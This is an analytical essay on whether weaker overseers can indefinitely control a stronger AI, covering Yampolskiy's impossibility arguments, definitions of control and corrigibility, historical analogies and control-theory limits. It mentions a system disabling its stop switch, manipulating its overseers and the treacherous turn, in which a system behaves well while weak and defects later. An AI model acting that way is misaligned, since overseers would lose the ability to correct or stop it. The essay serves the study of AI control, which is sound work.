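# Can a weaker agent control a stronger one indefinitely? The search for a proof, and why it matters for AI safety

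## What it would mean for a weaker agent to control a stronger one

Whether a weaker agent can control a stronger one indefinitely is an open question in the theory of artificial intelligence, related to older problems in engineering, economics and computer science. The weaker agent, or overseer, is a person, an institution or a less capable AI that tries to keep the stronger system within limits. The question matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the overseer would then be humanity. Nobody has published a general proof that such control is possible or that it is impossible, and there are partial theorems in support of each answer.

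People have worried about losing control of machines since the early years of computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in an essay for OpenMind, warned about machines whose purposes do not quite match those of the people who use them. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that whoever controls an "ultra-intelligent machine" will be controlled by it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes his remark. Before a theorem could confirm or refute these predictions and warnings, someone has to define "stronger", "control", "indefinitely" and "proof", each of which has several meanings.

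### Capability

One party can be stronger than another in computing power (how many steps of calculation it can carry out), knowledge (what it knows about the world and the other party), speed (how many decisions it makes in an hour) or range of actions (which moves are open to it). A party is often stronger in one of these ways and weaker in another. A chess arbiter who would lose to every grandmaster in a tournament can still stop the clocks and forfeit a player's game, and the players have no such power over him. He knows less about chess than they do, but his wider range of actions is enough for him to run the tournament.

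A capability gap is always a gap in some stated respect, and a theorem about a gap in computing power may be useless when the gap is in speed. This distinction is often missing from popular arguments. The physicist Max Tegmark, in a line that Yampolskiy quotes, observes that humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and infers that we might cede control once we are no longer the smartest on the planet. The tiger example shows that an advantage in one respect can make up for a deficit in another, but it leaves open whether an overseer could have an advantage in something other than intelligence.

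Russell's "gorilla problem", which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* describes, is harder to dismiss. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. The weaker party seems to have no compensating advantage. But the gorillas' ancestors did not design humans. In a passage included in Yampolskiy's survey, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter concede that control may be nearly impossible if the difference in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape, but they note that humans have the advantage of choosing the system's goals when they design it. This is a difference in range of actions that exists only before the system runs, and its value depends on how well the designers can use it.

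A capability gap does not create a control problem by itself, either. The economist Joshua Gans, again in Yampolskiy's collection, gives three conditions for a control problem. The first is that the two parties have different interests. Without that conflict, the overseer has nothing to enforce. The other two are that the AI has more power than the agent that switches it on, and that it wants more resources than agents of equal or lesser strength hold combined.

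### Control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define what there is to lose. It defines people as being in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who commands his fields but cannot cook, for example, stays hungry despite a great harvest. On this view, people could lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, because AI disrupted it, even if no AI gained control. They might also keep what they care about without commanding the AI.

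That is a sensible account of what people ultimately want, but it is too broad for theorems about two parties. Those theorems concern a narrower relation, the overseer's power to keep the stronger system's behaviour within limits the overseer sets. But Chin and colleagues are right that control is not all-or-nothing, and even this narrower relation takes at least four forms.

The most ambitious kind of control is steering, the power to bring a system to any state the overseer chooses. Engineers call a system controllable if some input will take it from any starting state to any end state in finite time. A more modest aim is to keep the system out of forbidden states, as a fence keeps a bull off the road without determining where in the field it stands. The ability to steer doesn't guarantee that the system can avoid those states, because a farmer who could lead the bull to any spot might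 still have to take it across the road to get there.

Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Almost anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku is correct, including people who could never have solved it. Someone who checks answers controls which answers go forward, but controls the system itself only if it has no other way to act on the world. Finally, an overseer may be able to correct or stop the system after it has started. This requires little foresight, but the overseer has to notice the trouble in time, and the system must not disable the switch or talk the overseer out of using it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give formal definitions that start from corrigibility, an agent's property of accepting correction and shutdown without working against them. They require the agent to follow a human's instructions without improperly influencing the human. The condition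 on influence is essential because a stop button gives a person little control if the system controls whether they want to press it.

Yampolskiy classifies control differently, into four types. He imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and drives to the nearest rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

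The car makes more of the decision at each step from explicit to delegated control. Yampolskiy concludes that people must either stay in charge, and so pass their own mistakes and malice on to the machine, or hand over decisions and lose all control. He thinks neither choice gives both control and safety. This dilemma may be real, but it does not depend on the capability gap, since a drunk passenger with explicit control of a very simple car is dangerous too. The example also leaves out an obvious arrangement, in which the passenger sets a limit (stop within two minutes, and never in a traffic lane) and the car picks the spot. The four types of control do not settle the question at issue, which is whether a passenger could enforce such a limit on a much cleverer car.

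Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, sets a more demanding standard. In *Control Inversion*, an essay that he presents on his site Keep the Future Human, meaningful human control requires five properties:

- comprehensibility: people can understand the system and what it does;
- goal modification: they can change what it aims at;
- behavioural boundaries: there are things it will not do;
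- decision override: they can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

Boundaries limit what a system can do, like the farmer's fence. Goal modification, override and shutdown are ways to correct or stop it, and an overseer needs comprehensibility to know when to use them. Aguirre holds that human slowness and narrow bandwidth, among other obstacles, put this level of control over a superintelligence essentially out of reach. Because he requires all five properties, a theorem that secured shutdown alone would not refute his position. But a system that nobody understands also fails his standard, even though people might still be able to switch it off.

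### Indefinitely

Yampolskiy's survey lists many definitions of the control problem. One is how to "maintain sufficient control, indefinitely, over entities substantially more intelligent" than humans. His reference list credits this wording to Andrew Critch and others, in the material for a 2018 course at the University of California, Berkeley, called Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence. In another, Russell wants systems with "an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence" to remain strictly under human control. The Berkeley definition requires less control than Russell's and covers a smaller gap in intelligence, but it says explicitly that control must last indefinitely. Together, the two definitions give the full meaning of indefinite control, which is control for all time and across a gap of any size.

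"For all time" is a demanding condition if there is any chance of failure. Suppose an overseer's safeguards have a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years. Their chance of lasting a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent, and their chance of lasting five centuries is below 1 per cent. Over unlimited time, the chance goes to zero. Control has a chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves each year after, the risks add up to 2 per cent, and the safeguards have at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, applied this kind of test in a 2006 message that Yampolskiy quotes, using as his criterion whether the cumulative probability of failure stays low over many rounds of self-modification.

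Self-modification makes the condition harder to meet because the controlled system changes. In a 2024 remark that opens the forum post *Designing for perpetual control*, Yampolskiy describes a system that keeps learning and rewriting its code, so any guarantee has to cover each new version as well as the one originally examined.

"For a gap of any size" can mean two things. One design might work however far the stronger system pulls ahead, or each size of gap might have a design that works, with no single design working for all of them. In the second case, an overseer would have to know how large the gap is, notice when it widens, and rebuild in time, possibly with the cooperation of the system that has just become stronger. A proof that a design exists for every gap could still leave the overseer with no safe way to move from one design to the next.

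### Proof

A possibility proof is a theorem that at least one design gives control under stated assumptions. The design must also be useful, because a computer that never does anything is under perfect control without solving the problem. Yampolskiy includes this requirement when he asks how humanity can remain safely in control "while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

An impossibility proof has to cover every design in a stated class. Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, compares sweeping claims about AI to the claim that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine. Such a claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, and a single counterexample refutes it. An impossibility proof also applies only to its stated class. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no procedure using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every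 angle into three equal parts, but the ancient Greeks already knew how to do it with a marked ruler. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in a passage near the end of Yampolskiy's paper, argues that a proof that no method of kind X will solve a problem is a reason to look carefully at methods outside X. He adds that people who offer such proofs are often careless about whether X includes everything one might try.

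The lack of a proof that such control is possible does not prove it impossible, partly because a missing proof only reflects what people have managed so far. The four-colour theorem, about how many colours a map needs, went unproved from 1852 to 1976 but was true all along. Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of "impossible", a mathematical proof from specified axioms and the admission "I can't see any way to do that", and says that he has only used the word in the second sense. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility.

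The strongest positive claim is that some design lets the weaker agent keep control forever, however large the gap between them. The strongest negative claim is that every design eventually fails, however small the gap. Both could be false, since a careful overseer might be able to control a slightly stronger system forever but a vastly stronger one for only ten years. Refuting one claim therefore doesn't establish the other.

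Yampolskiy defends something close to the negative claim. He found no proof that the control problem is solvable, which is also why he thinks AI builders should provide one, and he concludes that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. Failing to find a proof does not support that conclusion by itself, so it depends on his further arguments from several fields. Aguirre is more cautious. He allows that a technical route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through formally verified systems whose capability grows gradually, but he is pessimistic about the way companies build AI now.

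Anyone who meets a theorem about control can therefore put four questions to it:

1. In what respect is one party weaker?
2. What is controlled?
3. For how long?
4. Which assumption does the work?

Yampolskiy's easiest case is a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. The overseer may be the worse player, so the gap between them is in knowledge of the game. The overseer controls everything the program does, because a person can verify its source code line by line. This control lasts as long as the program stays fixed. It depends on the assumption that the program cannot change itself and can only mark one of nine squares, and has little to do with skill at tic-tac-toe.

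## The demand for a proof first, and the comparison with physics

A tic-tac-toe program is easy to control because a person can check all of it before it runs. Yampolskiy does not expect anyone to read a superintelligence line by line, but he does want an argument, before anyone builds one, that people could control it even in principle. He set out this demand in a preprint, *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), and repeated it in nearly the same words in his 2022 article. It rests on four premises:

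1. Computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they spend resources on it.
2. Nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable.
3. The burden of proof lies on whoever claims that it is solvable. Ideally the proof should be constructive, meaning that it produces a design and does not merely show that one exists.
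4. There seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can indefinitely keep control of a more intelligent one.

He concludes that superhuman AI is dangerous to build, and adds that it is very likely uncontrollable. In *I'm an AI expert*, published in The Hill in 2023, he worded the last premise more carefully, as a lack of "published evidence".

The premise about computer science is only half true. Theorists do look for impossibility results early, but engineers often proceed without a favourable theorem, even when they expect an attack. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA encryption system in 1977. It has let people with ordinary computers keep messages secret from governments with far larger ones, although nobody has proved that it is hard to split a large number into its prime factors, the problem RSA relies on. If someone had found a quick method, people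 would have lost secrets and money, then switched to another system.

A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug regulator refuses to license a drug until the manufacturer shows that it is safe, because the regulator fears a harmful drug more than a delayed one. Its refusal is not evidence that the drug is harmful. Similarly, the burden-of-proof premise may be a good reason not to build superintelligence yet, but it is not evidence that control is impossible. The regulator also accepts trials instead of a mathematical proof, because a bad reaction in a trial harms a few volunteers, while a failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

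Yampolskiy is inconsistent about whether the control problem can be solved. He lists four possibilities (solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable) and concedes that nobody knows with any confidence which applies to AI control, but a few lines earlier he says that the problem is not solvable. He also considers only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, arguing that anyone who could control that could control simpler systems too. This restriction makes sense for someone hoping to prove that control is possible, but a proof that nobody can control the hardest system would leave open whether easier ones can be controlled. He replies that technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case, which may be true but is a forecast, not part of a proof.

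The premise about missing evidence has wider support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats control of more capable systems by less capable ones as an open research problem. It mentions giving the overseer more computing power or having several capable systems debate each other, and warns that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. But there is also little evidence that such control would fail. Nobody has watched a superintelligence escape its overseers. People usually draw comparisons with animals instead, though animals did not design the species that came to dominate them.

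### The regress

Yampolskiy also argues that control by the weaker party is close to incoherent. He writes that whatever controls a superhuman agent has to be at least as smart as that agent. Engineers who want to control a superintelligence therefore need a second system at least as smart. That system is also a superintelligence, so they need a third to control it, and so on endlessly. He adds that people would need a well-controlled "super-superintelligence" before they could design a controlled superintelligence.

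All of this follows fairly easily from the opening claim, but that claim is what is in dispute. Someone who thinks that a weaker agent can sometimes control a stronger one will reject it, and the regress gives them no reason to change their mind. The claim is also false of many ordinary controls, such as a padlock, which is not as smart as a burglar. Yampolskiy could answer that a burglar with enough time and intelligence gets past any padlock, and he may be right, but then he needs an argument about how padlocks fail over time, and the hierarchy of ever-smarter controllers is no part of that argument.

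If the opening claim were true, it would be a problem for AIs as well. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Gans points out that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI faces its own control problem. A superintelligence that accepted this argument would have a reason not to build anything smarter than itself.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) offers a better reason for thinking that the two parties must be close in intellect. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes a form of control that people have over an authority when they can contest what it does. On the paper's reading, this requires similar cognitive reach, because people must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning has trouble telling a bad decision from a surprising one. This is a real difficulty for an overseer who judges decisions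 one at a time, but less of one for an overseer who decided beforehand which operations the surgeon may perform. The patient can also ask another surgeon.

In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an Into the Impossible interview with the physicist Brian Keating, Yampolskiy says that he can solve problems for agents at a lower level than his own but not at a higher one. Earlier in the interview, Keating raises an objection he attributes to the physicist David Deutsch, that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that has an explanation, so no AI is beyond them in principle. Yampolskiy grants most of this, saying that an average human with pencil and paper could probably figure out everything given infinite time. But he says nobody could read a proof a billion pages long, or react in time to a system that was just like a human but a billion times faster.

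This concession reduces the gap between the controller and the system it controls to a shortage of time and memory, rather than a mysterious difference of level. Mathematicians can study this definite disadvantage, and it is no longer obvious that the controller must match the system in everything.

### "Disobey!"

The article's argument about explicit control, in which the machine does literally what people tell it, looks more like a formal proof than any other part. Yampolskiy models this argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose that an AI carries out every order, and someone gives it the order "Disobey!" To obey, it has to disobey, so it violates the order whatever it does. It was therefore never under explicit control.

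The order has to mean "do not carry out this order". A system would carry it out exactly when it did not, which is a contradiction, so no system can do it. The reasoning is valid, but it applies equally to a dog or a soldier, and nobody concludes that soldiers cannot be disciplined. Because the argument does not depend on a gap in capability, the paradox is not evidence about whether a weaker agent can control a stronger one.

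The paradox also requires an order that refers to itself. Yampolskiy's longer version, "disobey my orders", creates no contradiction if it refers only to earlier orders. A car already told to stay off the motorway could obey the new order by driving onto it. A designer can therefore avoid the paradox by restricting what counts as an order. The paradox cannot arise in Yampolskiy's tic-tac-toe program, which he calls controllable "in every sense", because its user can only name a square. A more capable system could accept orders about the outside world (stop, turn left, stay below 50 kilometres an hour) but none about its own obedience. Or it could respond to a paradoxical order by stopping and reporting the contradiction. It would then fail to carry out one order but stay within every limit its overseer had set.

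Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from impossible orders such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because a system that follows "Disobey!" has to disobey. But the overseer is in the same position in both cases, since no system can carry out either order, and it would be foolish to make control depend on such orders. Gödel's 1931 theorem is a fair comparison. It shows that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a mechanical procedure leaves some arithmetical statement undecided. Mathematicians went on using arithmetic after the theorem ended their hope of a complete system.

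Delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for people, is at the other extreme. Yampolskiy criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster. He argues that an AI serving this distant, improved version of humanity would have to override or rewire present humanity. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, but it does not apply to a system that acts for people within limits that people today have set.

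The self-driving car that stops on the shoulder, or at a rest stop, falls between the extremes. Yampolskiy covers these cases in one short paragraph, where he says that each trades some safety for some control and guarantees neither. When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the article on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that treating two extremes and dismissing the rest does not support the claim that nothing in between could work. The same reader thought the paradox was mostly a matter of semantics. Another, Linda Linsefors, found that the summary focused on some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. She has a point, since those results are theorems and "Disobey!" is his weakest evidence.

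### From "not 100% safe" to "uncontrollable"

Yampolskiy begins his proof by saying he will show that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty". A few pages later he allows that designers could give up some capability for some control, and that such a system might be very beneficial with "only a limited degree of risk". Yet he concludes that no design for a controlled superintelligence is possible at all. His short version of the case, *The Uncontrollability of AI* in Daily Philosophy, contains both claims within a few paragraphs: the paradox rules out "full safe explicit control", and "no version of human control over AI is achievable".

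The modest claim is true of everything engineers make. No bridge is 100 per cent safe, but people still distinguish good bridges from bad ones. To reach the ambitious claim, Yampolskiy argues that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". But a 2 per cent chance of extinction is much better than a 90 per cent chance, and he seems to agree, because he also urges AI researchers to minimise the risk.

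A better way to connect the two claims is to consider unlimited time, over which safeguards are sure to fail unless the yearly risk shrinks fast enough. So the ambitious claim needs a reason why no overseer could reduce the risk that fast, and Yampolskiy looks for one in physics.

### Perpetual motion

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that controlling it is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which is as impossible as perpetual motion. He expects people to do a good job with the next few models and to "keep up for a while". But the systems keep learning, changing themselves and meeting malicious people, and at some point, he says, the cognitive gap is too big. The builders would have to write the most complex software ever with no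 bugs on the first try, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the reasoning in hundreds of podcast conversations, including this interview, into separate premises. They did not judge whether the premises were true. They classify "a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible" as a factual premise, and the claim that permanent control of a superintelligence is analogous to building a perpetual safety machine as a definitional one. That classification seems right, and it shows where the argument is weak, because physics supports the premise about motion but a definition cannot extend that support to safety.

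Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because they can measure energy and no process creates it. A machine that returns to its starting state after each cycle does net work equal to the heat it takes in minus the heat it gives off. If it takes in no heat, it can do no net work. The second law of thermodynamics sets a stricter limit for engines that run on heat. No engine working between a hot temperature T<sub>h</sub> and a cold one T<sub>c</sub>, measured from absolute zero, can convert more than the fraction 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub> of its heat intake to work. With steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one third, so physicists can reject a claim of 40 per cent without examining the engine's design.

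This is what an impossibility proof for every design looks like, but nobody has found a quantity that does for safety what energy does in physics. *Designing for perpetual control* tries to supply one. A motion machine runs down, whereas the post's "perpetual learning machine" loses its potential to run as its makers intended, because each contact with the world may modify it and engineers cannot correct all the modifications. The post says the two machines resemble each other only "in some ways". It asserts that complex evolutionary dynamics must make correction fail in the long run, but it gives no law from which that would follow.

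Correction can sometimes succeed despite constant imperfections. Every telephone line adds noise to messages, but Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that a sender can make the chance of error as small as desired by adding the right kind of redundancy and keeping the rate of transmission below the line's capacity. This theorem does not prove that people can control a superintelligence, which, unlike noise, could study their methods and look for weaknesses. But it is a counterexample to the claim that imperfections always pile up. The law of conservation of energy also allows a machine to run for as long as someone supplies it with fuel. Overseers can likewise keep inspecting and repairing, and the question is whether the work needed grows faster than they can supply it.

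A reader of the same post pointed out that humanity is also a perpetual learning machine. It keeps changing, its tools become more dangerous, and nobody can guarantee that it will never destroy itself. If learning without end makes disaster inevitable, then humanity faces inevitable disaster even without AI. This makes the argument's conclusion less specific to machines, though it does not refute the argument.

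The history of perpetual motion gives some support to Yampolskiy's case, though he does not use it. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying on a long record of failure rather than a proof, and it was right. In the same announcement it refused further attempts to square the circle, double the cube and trisect the angle with ruler and compass, all of which mathematicians later proved impossible. Repeated failure can therefore be good evidence that a problem has no solution, but people had been failing at these problems for centuries, and at some of them for two thousand years, while research on AI control is a few decades old.

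### Which came first, the theory or the machine

Yampolskiy asks for one result before one kind of machine is built. The Berkeley course that supplied a definition of indefinite control similarly asked whether anyone could offer a formal solution, before deployment, to guarantee humanity's safety. These demands are narrower than a rule that theory must always come before engineering. That rule would be wrong, because historically each has sometimes come first.

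Nuclear energy came from theory. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a chain reaction in September 1933, when he knew of no element that would sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. By then the physicists knew why they would be able to control it. Fission releases most of its neutrons almost at once, far too fast for anyone to respond, but physicists in Washington had discovered in 1939 that some emerge later. These delayed neutrons make up under 1 per cent of the total and emerge up to about a minute after fission. If the operators keep the reaction weak enough that it would die out without them, its power rises slowly enough for a person to push in a control rod.

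Here a slow overseer controlled a very fast process, and theory had shown beforehand that this would work. The key assumption was that uranium always behaves in the same way and does not learn what the operators are watching for.

In the summer of 1942, during the same war, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could be hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the globe. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, because the heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. Further work supported him, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They assumed reaction rates at the upper end of what was plausible and still found that the reaction would die out. Even then they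 recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

This case is the closest precedent for what Yampolskiy wants. People foresaw a catastrophe that they could not have survived, and before taking the risk they looked for a reason why it could not happen. They needed only an upper limit, not a detailed prediction of the explosion. They still were not certain, and a serious mistake their successors made in a related calculation shows that a theory worked out in advance can leave something out. On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, expecting a yield of about 6 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, added to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

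With steam engines, by contrast, the machine came before the theory. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the limits of heat engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson stated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Control of the engines also came before its theory. In 1788 James Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that closed the valve as the engine sped up. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical account of when such governors are stable, after engineers had controlled engines for eighty years without a proof that they could.

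They had accidents because they lacked the theory. Boilers burst on ships and in factories throughout the nineteenth century, and in 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state adopted boiler rules two years later, and American engineers published a national code in 1915. Nobody could have written that code in 1712, because its requirements were based on how boilers had been seen to fail.

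Steam engineers could learn in this way because a burst boiler left other engineers alive to study the wreckage, and the next boiler obeyed the same physics. Igniting the atmosphere would have left nobody to learn from the mistake. The case for demanding a theory first is therefore strong when the first failure may be the last, and weak when failures are small and instructive. Yampolskiy drew the same distinction on the Lex Fridman Podcast. After a hacked account, he said, "you get a new password" and move on, but with an existential risk "you only get one chance". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has also appeared on the podcast, thinks that developers will improve AI gradually and that countermeasures will keep up. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's arguments and found no disagreement about whether extinction is bad or what AI can do now. The two men differ over how fast capability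 will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

AI is not clearly like either the boiler or the bomb. People have survived every AI failure so far and learned from many of them. But those lessons help with a superintelligence only if it fails in similar ways, and overseers would learn the wrong lesson from a system that behaved well while it was weak and stopped when it no longer had to. Yampolskiy mentions this possibility, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, as a reason keeping control is harder than getting it. If treacherous turns are likely, AI resembles the bomb more than the boiler.

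### Every design, and the failures so far

Yudkowsky objects to impossibility claims because they cover every design anyone will ever think of. One of his examples, in the 2008 chapter that Yampolskiy quotes, is the claim that nobody can get useful energy from nuclear reactions. Ernest Rutherford, who knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone, dismissed the prospect as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction within days. Rutherford had considered the methods he knew, which did not include the chain reaction. Yudkowsky adds that "every possible mind design" includes human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. Anyone trying to prove that no mind could be friendly would have to show why these people are not counterexamples.

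This is a good reply to the claim that no design exists, but a poor one to the demand for a proof before building. Rutherford's mistake did not make it safe to assume that a reactor would work. Yudkowsky himself thinks it more likely that the problem can be solved but that nobody will solve it in time. He has said that he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on it and "no penalty for failing at it", which are roughly the conditions the steam engineers had.

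Christiano gives a different reason not to infer impossibility from failure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he says that if one makes up algorithmic problems at random, many will be impossible. Of the rest, many can be solved with a year of effort, and many others with ten or a hundred years. Cleanly stated problems are rarely both solvable and hugely laborious, he says. He gives factoring, the problem behind RSA, as an example of one on which people keep making piecemeal progress. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with colleagues, summarises his view that we learn little about how hard AI safety problems are from the fact that many are still unsolved.

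If little follows from a decade or two of failure, as the rule of thumb suggests, optimists cannot assume that a solution is near either. Christiano claims little more than a reasonable chance, and put the odds of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. His experience is also with clean problems, and the control problem may not be one. If it proves really hard, he expects the most likely reason to be that every clean version of it is impossible to solve, leaving only a messy version that would take a great deal of ordinary work.

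AI Impacts also asked Christiano what he would think if aligning AI of the current kind turned out to be impossible. He said it would depend on what exactly people had found out. They might learn that there is no perfectly scalable method, meaning one that can turn an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an equally sophisticated one that does what people want. He would not find that "necessarily that damning", because a method might still work almost all the time. Yampolskiy, who asks for zero bugs over a hundred years, would consider such a method a failure.

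## Control theory: how much a regulator must know and do

Control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots, can establish limits by accounting for information, much as physicists rule out perpetual motion by accounting for energy. Information is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and three bits settle a choice among eight. Several theorems give a minimum number of bits that a controller needs, however clever it is. Yampolskiy counts control theory among the fields that support his case, but Edwin Chong, a control engineer he quotes, is less pessimistic. Chong describes the AI problem as "one of controlling controllers" and thinks it is not so different, in principle, from the problems in his field's textbooks.

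### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published one of the oldest of these limits in 1956. He imagined a game in which a disturbance moves first, a regulator sees the move and replies, and the two moves together determine the outcome.

Suppose a ferry crosses a river with eight equally likely currents, and its rudder has only two settings. With the rudder fixed at either setting, each current carries the boat to a different landing place. A pilot who watches the current can reach the same landing place in two different currents by using a different setting for each. She cannot do this for three currents, because two of them would share a setting and so carry the boat to different places. The ferry therefore has at least four possible landing places. In bits, the disturbances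 have a variety of log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3, the pilot's responses have log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1, and the outcomes have at least 3 − 1 = 2. To land at the same place every time, she would need at least eight settings.

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a general limit on regulation. The variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's responses. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) relates the law to Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove.

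The law holds only if different disturbances, met by the same response, give different outcomes. A ferry that hauls itself along a chain does not meet this condition. It reaches the same jetty in all eight currents, so its pilot needs only one response. Ashby left such cases out of the law because they make the regulator's task too easy, but he knew they were common. Many different bites and blows, for example, have almost no effect on a tortoise because of its shell. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on a cybernetics website, includes these cases by subtracting a further term for buffering.

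A missing network connection acts as a buffer for an overseer, because it blocks whatever the stronger system tries to send without anyone having to think of a reply. Under the law of requisite variety, an overseer who limits the system's moves beforehand therefore needs far fewer responses than one who has to answer each move.

### Does a regulator need a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's states. This means that the regulator does the same thing whenever the system is in the same state. A regulator is optimal in this sense if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible by minimising their entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The paper's title has become a famous slogan in cybernetics, but the theorem does not show that every regulator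 must contain a model of the system it regulates. If that were true, a person who could not model a superintelligence could not control one.

To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator's actions sometimes produce outcome A and sometimes outcome B. The regulator could make outcomes more predictable by shifting some of its choices towards whichever of the two is more common overall, so it is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

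The "model" in this theorem is only a table that matches states to actions. A ferry pilot with a card listing the right rudder setting for each current has such a model, even if she knows nothing about water. *Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) compares such a table to what a computer already acquires in "model-free" learning, where it finds good actions by trial and error. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, quoted on the LessWrong page of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, says the theorem's original paper may have the "most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. He says the claim is false if making a model means reconstructing a system's parts and structure.

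Two examples on the same page show how little the theorem offers an overseer. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit (177 Celsius) is a good regulator by this definition, because the temperature is predictable. One commenter argues that the theorem does not apply to an ordinary thermostat, because the thermostat measures the room's temperature but not the weather that disturbs it.

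Conant and Ashby thought that regulators that wait for an error before correcting it were inferior. A cow's brain responds when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can start producing heat before its temperature drops. An overseer who corrects errors only after seeing them doesn't need much of a model, but some errors will always get through. That is acceptable in a heating system, but not where a single error could be fatal.

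*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2021) repairs the theorem so that it applies to models in the ordinary sense. Its regulator observes the system, stores what it learns in a limited memory, and only later finds out which task it has to perform. If the range of possible tasks is wide enough, the memory has to keep everything that the observations revealed about the system's state. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer a superintelligence towards whatever goal people choose later. It is less of a problem for an overseer with one narrow, fixed task, such as keeping the system out of a few forbidden states.

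### The price of control in bits

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out in 2000 how much an observation is worth to a controller. If ΔH is the number of bits by which the controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state, their bound is

ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I

Here ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction in uncertainty that any action could achieve without observing the system, and I is the information the controller has about the system's state when it acts. Each bit of that information lets the controller remove at most one further bit of uncertainty.

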